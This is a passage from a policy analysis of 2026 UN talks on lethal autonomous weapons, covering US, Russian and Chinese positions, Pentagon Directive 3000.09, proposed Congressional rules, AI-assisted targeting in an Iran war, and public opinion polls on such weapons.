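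The experts finished on 4 September 2026. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises what The Washington Post learned about the last day from documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. The session was closed to campaigners, and the UN's cameras were off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and proposed changes faster than small delegations could follow. They cut requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that their users consider ethics, and that a human review an AI system's chosen targets before an attack.

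Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that the final version left out how states design and develop the weapons, and covered only the laws of war instead of all international law. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Belgium had warned at the March session against a "consensus spree", in which delegates keep deleting paragraphs until nobody objects.

A good deal survived. 日本時事新聞 reports that the text leaves out cases where the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. That exclusion would cover most of the drones in Ukraine that finish an attack on a vehicle a pilot has marked. For the weapons it does cover, the text sets out several measures:

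- a responsible human chain of command;
- suitable limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation;
- a way to stop or disable the weapon, where feasible;
- safeguards against biased data and against people trusting the machine too much.

It also says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC complained that the experts had only restated general principles and agreed on no prohibitions. The complaint is largely fair, since an army could use a fully autonomous drone and still follow all of these measures. But they would rule out some practices. Limits on area and duration, for example, would be hard to reconcile with Russian drones that reportedly search for targets over Kyiv until they run out of fuel.

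### Three proposals for November

Delegations came to the November conference with competing plans for what the experts should do next.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
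| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | A text of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven countries argued that governments should settle their remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of discussing them again beforehand. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, allowed an extra year.

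In a paper of 4 November, American officials argued for a non-binding text because states could revise it as the technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. They added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians when used well, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The experts would report to the following review conference in 2031. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

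### How the mandate shrank

Russia began with a procedural objection to letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak. Diplomats had expected this before the conference opened, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) that the dispute disrupted the first day. Members failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure that week.

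The most detailed account of what followed comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but the changes in wording he reports fit the text that members finally adopted:

1. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
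2. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present seemed to understand.
3. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
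5. Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. the first had become "elaborate" and the second had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. The Guardian's report apparently included no Russian reply. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia says that existing law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

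Under the adopted mandate, the experts will examine how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, what would help armies follow them, and whether states need to write down or develop the law further. They will then recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Their first session starts on 1 March 2027.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half full or half empty. The experts now have a bigger task, because they must write the text itself rather than a list of elements. But they have only 20 days, fewer than under any of the three proposals, and their recommendation also needs consensus. Russia and the United States can therefore block a binding protocol in 2028 the same way they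 did in 2026.

### What 163 votes were for

Other countries can outvote the great powers in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine abstained, including China.

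The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because "an instrument" need not be binding. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of a binding one, but according to Jurist these included states that were merely open to negotiating it. Even so, 98 is well over half the number of CCW members. In August the campaign had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

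Some less powerful military states are also reluctant. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. A year earlier, France and Germany had backed a joint paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of more than 40 states. Campaigners welcomed that paper as a step towards regulation. Governments can evidently want the talks to move forward without agreeing to be bound by the result.

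### China's conditional yes

China has expressed more support for a treaty than either of the other two powers. In October 2024 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement that AI weapons should remain under human control. A year later the ministry said China supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", and that the CCW was the best place to discuss it. At the November conference, according to The Guardian, China was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one.

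None of this commits China to much. Its diplomats have not said publicly which conditions must mature, and three weeks before the conference they abstained on a resolution that asked only for negotiations to begin. Every member, including China, joined the consensus on the weak mandate, and the conference's final document does not record which of them wanted a stronger one.

China also gives up little by its support. It wants to prohibit only weapons that have all five traits listed in its 2022 paper, and no army is likely to want such weapons. The countries it competes with were also certain to block a stronger text. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a government set on arming has a strong incentive to sound peaceful. Beijing could also publicise Washington's opposition, as Xinhua did when it reported the September deletions under a headline about the United States and Russia weakening safety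 clauses. China might still accept a real limit, but nobody has yet tested this by offering one.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The United States and China have gone further in private talks than in Geneva. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most dangerous decision either government could hand to a machine, but the promise was easy to make, since a false alarm that set off a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both, and neither had announced any wish to automate the decision.

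Neither country can check the other's launch software, and other nuclear powers may be less careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that all of them would respect a limit on automating launch decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

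After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel does not limit any weapons, but if a drone malfunctioned, one side could use it to explain the malfunction before the other side retaliated.

In November, while delegates were meeting in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, and counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without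 giving details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Bessent spoke of "major military actions", but "major" is vague. It would surely cover a strike on a foreign capital but probably not one drone's attack on one truck. "Involved" is also vague, because a human is involved in every attack by a fully autonomous weapon, if only by launching it. On that interpretation, both countries could build and use such weapons without breaking the understanding. The American delegation in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

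Officials on both sides can still cite the understanding when they argue for keeping a person in the decision. The new dialogue is an obvious place to define "major".

### Voluntary declarations

The United States has generally preferred voluntary principles that it writes itself. In February 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that American diplomats based it on Pentagon policy. The United States told the UN in 2024 that the later version contains ten measures that apply to every military use of AI. Dozens of governments have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

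The Hague summit was the first in a series on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons, and that the United States and China did not, although both had endorsed the first summit's statement. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

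Fear of a cheating rival does not easily explain these refusals. Nobody could have enforced the declaration against the United States, and signing it would not have required the country to give up any weapons. The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the American argument, made nine months later, that a voluntary text was the best option for autonomous weapons.

### Distrust, or a wish to have the weapons?

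Pessimists argue that governments would accept restraint if they could rely on their rivals to do the same. A simpler explanation for the failure in Geneva is that some governments want fully autonomous weapons and would refuse a ban even if everyone else obeyed it. Game theorists would call the first situation a trust dilemma and the second something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

Some American statements fit the first explanation. In 2023 the State Department feared, in Breaking Defense's summary, that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that actually complied. But the United States based its November 2026 paper on the benefits of autonomy and the convenience of voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law is enough, and neither argument is about cheating.

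A government worried mainly about its rivals also has an obvious counter-offer, a protocol that takes effect only once those rivals have joined. The nuclear test ban treaty, for example, cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. No such offer from Washington or Moscow appears in the published accounts of the November talks.

The September deletions support the same conclusion. An army that promises to use only predictable weapons gives up little, even if its enemy breaks the same promise, because a commander has few uses for a weapon that behaves unpredictably. American officials were probably more worried that other countries would use the word "predictable" to challenge weapons that rely on machine learning. Xinhua reported that some of the deleted requirements resembled existing rules in a directive the Pentagon was then rewriting. This suggests that American officials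 objected less to the standards than to losing the freedom to change them.

Official arguments are imperfect evidence of motives, because a diplomat may prefer to raise a legal objection than to admit fear. Distrust is also part of the reason the Pentagon wants autonomous systems, since it wants them largely because of China. And the United States and China would have had little reason to discuss human control in Lima and Shenzhen if distrust did not matter.

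The second explanation is most convincing for Russia, which is at war, probably already uses a fully autonomous drone, and refused to accept even the word "negotiate". Both explanations seem to apply to the United States. China's position is impossible to judge until it has to accept or reject a specific limit. Better verification might therefore change the American position and perhaps the Chinese one, but it would probably make no difference to Russia while the war lasts.

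The experts' sessions in 2027 and 2028 could show why the United States resists a binding protocol. If American diplomats start asking how compliance would be checked, or insist that China join, distrust is probably holding them back. If they object to any binding text, whatever it contains, they probably want to keep the option of using the weapons.

### A treaty without the great powers

Løvold concludes that governments serious about restricting the weapons will have to negotiate elsewhere. They could hold their own conference, as the countries that banned landmines did, or start negotiations through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Either route would avoid the veto, but the countries that used the veto would stay outside the treaty.

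日本時事新聞 explains why that troubles Japan. Its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea either abstained or voted against the October resolution, and its ally the United States voted against it. A treaty that none of them joined would restrict Japan's forces but not the weapons pointed at Japan. In 2024 the Japanese government said it wanted "effective rules" that the technologically advanced countries would accept, not legally binding provisions. Other countries that face a great power across a border or a narrow sea have the same reason to stay out of such a treaty, and they include many of the states that could afford the weapons.

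A treaty could do more to limit the spread of the weapons to everyone else. Dozens of countries in Latin America, Africa and Europe might promise never to buy them, which would matter if the weapons became as cheap and common as the signatories of the 2015 open letter feared. Members could also refuse to export the weapons or their components, but this would have a limited effect because many important suppliers would not be members. Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones, Israel voted against the October resolution, and Turkey and South Korea have resisted a binding agreement.

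The great powers seem to think that a treaty could affect them even if they stayed out of it. Under CCW rules they could have let other countries write a protocol and then declined to join, yet Russia spent a week preventing negotiations and the United States proposed a voluntary text instead. They may simply have wanted to avoid criticism. The United States also has a more practical concern, because it normally fights alongside allies. Allies that had banned fully autonomous weapons might refuse to host American ones, share targeting data with them or join operations that used them.

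## Whether armed forces will keep humans in the decision

Armed forces have their own reasons to keep people in charge of their weapons. An autonomous drone that makes a mistake may kill soldiers on its own side, and a commander will have to answer for it. Officers also spend their careers learning when to use force, and may not want to hand that judgement to software. Critics of the pessimistic argument think these motives will keep a human in the decision even if governments refuse to sign a treaty in Geneva.

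### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The usual example is Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, which has an automatic mode for attacks too fast or too heavy for its crew to handle. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

In the first accident, on 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew trusted the classification and fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report, they had about a minute to decide and knew little about what other units could see, because they lacked some of their communications equipment.

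On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, expecting to give a separate order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The missiles hit a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights over a region with about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a system that got only one identification in a million wrong would make about three errors in three million chances. The board found that the army had trained crews to trust the software, and recommended giving crews more control.

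The board's advice supports the critics, since accidents led military experts to want more human involvement. But the army kept the automatic mode because a crew facing a dozen missiles at once cannot examine each one. In the Tornado accident, people did approve the shot, but they had little information beyond the machine's mistaken identification.

### When fear of friendly fire runs out

Drones that hunt for ground targets could produce many more of these errors. If an army launched 100,000 of them in a year, and each examined four friendly vehicles while searching for targets, there would be 400,000 chances to attack the wrong side. Even if the software got only one in a thousand wrong, it would attack 400 friendly vehicles, which few generals would accept.

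An army could also lose access to foreign bases if its autonomous weapons make mistakes. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, warned that a single incident involving allied troops or local civilians could lead a host country to restrict American access to its territory or airspace. An enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. The United States fights far from home and depends on other countries' airfields, so it has more to lose from these restrictions than Russia or China.

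These motives are weakest where autonomy is most useful. A Russian drone searching for targets over Kyiv cannot hit Russian soldiers, because none are there. The same is true of a drone hunting missile launchers deep inside enemy territory. Commanders are also held responsible when soldiers die because a weapon waited too long for approval, so fear of blame can be a reason to remove human approval as well as to keep it. Officers' attachment to their own authority may also weaken once the new US command for autonomous warfare gives some of them careers that depend on the technology.

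Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official, is more confident. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he also thought Congress should write the human role into law. His confidence seems reasonable for an army in peacetime, but a reliable weapon can still be fully autonomous, so putting reliability first may only delay removing the human until the software improves.

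### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive is the most detailed public rule that any of the three powers has on autonomous weapons. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, a new autonomous weapon has to pass through several stages:

1. Its designers must make sure that the people using it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
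3. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot do so, it must stop or ask the operator for more instructions.
4. Before the armed forces field it, senior officials must approve it again. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.
5. If machine learning or anything else changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

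This procedure does not require a person to approve each attack. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires human judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour could meet that standard without seeing any of the targets.

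American officials were deliberately vague about how much human judgement is "appropriate". They told the UN in 2016 that the right amount depends on circumstances, as Just Security notes, and a 2018 government paper made the same argument. This is sensible up to a point, because a gun that shoots at missiles needs less supervision than a drone that attacks trucks. But an official could also find circumstances to justify almost any weapon.

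The standard still sets some requirements. Operators must have training that covers the weapon's limits and a display they can readily understand. The people who authorise an attack must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war. A Patriot crew that had met these conditions in 2003 might have questioned the software's output.

### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Many weapons never reach the senior officials. The table applies the 2023 text to some typical cases.

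| Weapon | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that can attack only what a pilot has marked | No |
| The same drone with a built-in autonomous mode, even if normally off | Yes |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed warship from missiles | No |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vehicle from enemy equipment | No, since 2023 |
| Drone that chooses its own targets and attacks people | Yes |
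| Laboratory prototype | Not until formal development |

The second row matters most for the pessimists' argument, because distrust most easily leads armed forces to hold an autonomous mode in reserve. The directive requires senior officials to examine any weapon with such a mode, so the Pentagon cannot build up a reserve of them without its leadership knowing, though outsiders would probably not find out.

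The exemption for guns that protect uncrewed vehicles is wider than it looks. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon to defend itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without any senior official having approved it, provided it did not target humans, although tanks usually have people inside. Almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could also count as self-defence.

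The 2023 revision loosened the rules for air defence too. A supervised system can now avoid the senior review even if its operator is somewhere else. Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails, the weapon can keep firing with nobody there to supervise it. In practice it would then be fully autonomous, at least until the link came back.

Even when a weapon needs the review, the deputy secretary of defense may waive it "in cases of urgent military need". A government is most likely to declare such a need during a war, or when it believes a rival is about to gain an advantage. The safeguard is therefore easiest to remove when the pressure to field autonomous weapons is greatest. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, which makes granting one somewhat riskier politically but gives Congress no power to stop it.

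### A review that nobody had needed

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The directive that requires the review had then been in force for almost seven years. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy and killing power to need the review, or officials had granted waivers.

If no programme had qualified for review, the review may have worked as a deterrent, because a company that wants a quick sale has good reason to leave a human approval step in its drone and avoid two rounds of senior approval. But there would also have been no qualifying programmes if the technology had not been ready or the armed forces had not wanted such weapons. The record is weak evidence of what the officials would do with a weapon that commanders badly wanted.

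The Pentagon has since become less open. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. A law passed for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress annually through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so Congress should know more than the public does.

Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version made approval easier. It is longer than the original, but it includes a flowchart and sets up a working group to guide officials. Klare said programme managers could now see clearly what they had to do. Mary Wareham, a leading campaigner against the weapons, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint", and Horowitz himself said it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

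Pentagon staff also do not always closely follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI, according to a congressional watchdog report published in October 2026 and described by Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects surveyed included target-recognition systems. The guidelines are separate from the senior review, but Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, so weak compliance with the guidelines is a bad sign for compliance with the review.

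### The 90-day rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted in Gallego) and directs agencies to end contracts with some AI companies that try to limit how the government uses their products. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

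The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to remove human control. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal, the update should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. This is much weaker than requiring human approval of each target, but it reflects commanders' interest in weapons that follow orders.

Gallego asked how the revised policy would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that he wanted answers by 26 June. The following week he told NOTUS he had heard nothing from Hegseth's office.

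The deadline fell on 3 September. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a new version of the directive, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the new version without announcing it. The law requires the Pentagon to give Congress's defence committees an explanation of any change within 30 days, but not to publish that explanation.

Small edits to the Pentagon's rules could matter more than a new statement of principle. The Pentagon could widen the exemption for self-defence, or let a more junior official grant waivers, without changing the wording on human judgement. It could also tighten the rules by specifying how closely an operator must define a group of targets, as Just Security recommends. That would settle whether a semi-autonomous swarm may keep hunting for tanks that have scattered.

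### What Congress might put into law

The Pentagon can change or withdraw a directive whenever it wants. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would turn the existing review process into law, which would bind later defence secretaries until Congress changed it. The provision largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft.

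The draft goes further than the directive on what a weapon must be able to do. According to the Arms Control Association, the weapon must let operators supervise and stop it, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and give the controller enough data to monitor it. It must also record how it selected its targets. Those records could help investigators after an accident and might one day provide the evidence Altmann wants for checking a treaty.

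Taken literally, these requirements would rule out an American version of Russia's V2U without a radio, since nobody could monitor the drone or stop it after launch. This would limit full autonomy where jamming makes it most attractive. The armed forces would probably seek exceptions, or argue that an automatic return to base counts as a fail-safe. NOTUS reports that the draft does not define human judgement in an attack, so an operator might be able to stop the weapon but know almost nothing about its target.

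The committee also included much of Senator Mark Kelly's proposal on "ultimate human responsibility". He intended it to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The draft would prohibit any use of AI or autonomy in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House of Representatives' draft focuses on software that advises people. It would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems that recommend targets or otherwise "materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's draft mostly covers the weapons themselves, so the two would complement each other.

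Neither had become law by early December 2026. *The Washington Sun* reported that month, in an article on chip exports, that Congress was still weighing what to include in the annual defence bill. Congress could still change or drop the provisions on autonomy before the president signs the bill.

The effect of the Senate's rules may depend on funding. They would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, just as it took on a new class of weapon whose software may change every few weeks. The office would probably test fewer weapons or test each one less, as happened with the Osprey, leaving commanders with less of the evidence that is supposed to justify their confidence.

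### Approval at speed in the Iran war

A human can approve every attack and still have little influence over what the weapons hit. This happened with a single aircraft in the Tornado accident, but software that proposes targets can make it routine.

The American military's Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find and rank targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran in February 2026. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. This did not make the weapons autonomous, because Maven advised people who then ordered the strikes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude or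 any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

A total of a thousand strikes in a day does not show whether human approval was careful or a formality. That rate is one strike every 86 seconds, but if 20 teams divided the work, each would have had nearly half an hour per target. Staff had probably also chosen many of the targets before the war, as armies normally do with bases and air defences. To judge how careful the approval was, an investigator would need to know how many people checked the targets, how long they took and how often they rejected one.

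One of the strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 120 children. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials also blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

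If outdated data was the cause, the strike is weak evidence against AI in particular. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because intelligence staff had put the wrong building on a target list, with no AI involved. The harder problem is that a person who checks a suggestion against the same database that produced it will usually agree with it. The reviewer needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the street, rather than more time.

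An approval record can reveal very little. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct target. Careful reviewers with good information catch 40 of the mistakes, while hurried ones catch five.

| | Careful reviewers | Hurried reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Targets approved | 960 | 995 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 99.5% |
| Wrong targets attacked | 10 | 45 |

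The hurried reviewers let through more than four times as many mistakes, but the approval rates look similar, and in both cases a person approved every strike. An army could detect the difference by adding known false targets to the list and counting how many its staff reject. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Directive 3000.09 barely addresses this problem, since it excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon system. The directive would then cover that software, but this might put so many programs under review that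 officials would approve them hastily.

Nominal approval makes the pessimists' forecast less likely in one way and more likely in another. It gives an army much of the speed of full autonomy without a change of doctrine, so governments may feel less need to remove the human officially, and their weapons would remain semi-autonomous on paper. But once commanders are used to approving whatever the software suggests, removing the approval step will seem like a minor change, and it may seem overdue after a war in which the communications link kept failing.

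### Rules in China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia has published a procedure comparable to Directive 3000.09. Russian diplomats have said at the UN talks that each state should decide how people control its weapons, and that direct control need not be the only method. Russia's use of the V2U suggests that Russian commanders either have no rule requiring a person to approve each target or can easily ignore it.

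China's 2022 paper would be stricter than the American directive in one respect, because it treats an autonomous weapon as acceptable only if humans can suspend it at any time. A drone with no radio could not meet that condition. The Chinese engineers who said on state television that their swarm could finish a mission with no signal were, on the face of it, describing a weapon that would not meet it either. But the paper is a proposal for an international agreement, and nothing public shows that it binds the Chinese military.

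The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the armed forces could push China toward fully autonomous weapons or away from them. Leaders who worry about losing command have reason to reject a weapon that nobody can recall. But if they doubt their officers' competence or loyalty, they might prefer software that carries out its instructions exactly. Chinese planners are also unsure what the United States will do, but they can read the 2023 directive and see which weapons need senior approval. If the Pentagon keeps the revised version secret, they will have to guess which weapons need that approval.

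## Whether public opinion, engineers and companies can hold governments back

Voters may object to fully autonomous weapons, engineers may refuse to work on them, and companies may refuse to sell the software. Pessimists expect this pressure to fail once a government fears that a rival is ahead.

### What people tell pollsters

Most people dislike the idea of fully autonomous weapons. In late 2018, the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 adults in 26 countries how they felt about using weapons in war that select and attack targets without human intervention. Campaigners against the weapons commissioned the survey, and Ipsos published the results in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019).

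| Country | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 countries | 22% | 61% | 17% |
| United States | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| China | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| Russia | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| India | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| South Korea | 15% | 74% | 11% |
| Turkey | 12% | 78% | 10% |

Two-thirds of opponents said that letting machines kill crosses a moral line. Fewer than half worried about technical failures, so more reliable weapons would not win most opponents over. Two years later, Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again put opposition at 61%, this time across 28 countries. Opposition ranged from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74.

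A newer survey found more tolerance. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. An AI system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. This does not prove that opinion has softened since 2018, because Jungherr and colleagues described a "defense system" on a battlefield, which sounds much less alarming than a weapon that searches for targets.

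Opposition in polls has had little visible effect on policy. In 2018, people in Turkey and South Korea were among the most opposed to fully autonomous weapons, yet both governments preferred a non-binding agreement in November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that 73% of people in ten European countries wanted their governments to work towards a ban. At the time, none of those governments was working for new international law. Belgium and Ireland have since proposed a binding protocol, but Germany, which was also in the poll, still prefers a non-binding text. The issue rarely decides how people vote, so governments risk little by ignoring the polls.

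### When people hear about a rival

Before he worked at the Pentagon, Michael Horowitz ran an experiment to see how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Some respondents answered a question about the weapons without any context. Others first read that other countries were developing them, or that they would protect American troops. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not.

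*How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) reports that 48% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure when the question gave no context. Support rose significantly when the question made the weapons seem more necessary. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that Horowitz told a student audience that people's moral qualms go away once they hear that adversaries already have the technology. That probably overstates the effect, since Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote the Duck of Minerva article, described the same respondents as only "somewhat less averse". But even a small shift would matter, because opponents led by just ten points and would have lost that lead if one respondent in twenty had changed sides.

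*AI on the Battlefield*, a later experiment that surveyed 2,500 Americans, similarly found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Since news about allies also raised support, fear of an enemy cannot be the whole explanation. Some people may accept a weapon more readily once it seems normal. Competition from other countries did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Voters in a trust dilemma would answer in roughly this way, because they would want mutual restraint but would not want their country to abstain alone.

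Carpenter objected that Horowitz had asked leading questions. Horowitz had told people about possible benefits but not about civilian deaths or malfunctioning robots, so naturally some became more favourable. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had wanted to find out how firm the opposition was, and that he already expected bad news to increase it. He accepted that his respondents were a convenience sample, not a representative one.

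Carpenter is right that the experiment cannot show what people think when they hear both sides. But Horowitz's questions are more realistic for predicting whether opinion will restrain a government, because a government that wants the weapons will talk about rivals and soldiers' lives. Americans who favour the weapons already give these reasons. According to Good Authority, a political science site, they mostly mention protecting "our troops" and the danger of robot arms races, and hardly ever mention foreign civilians.

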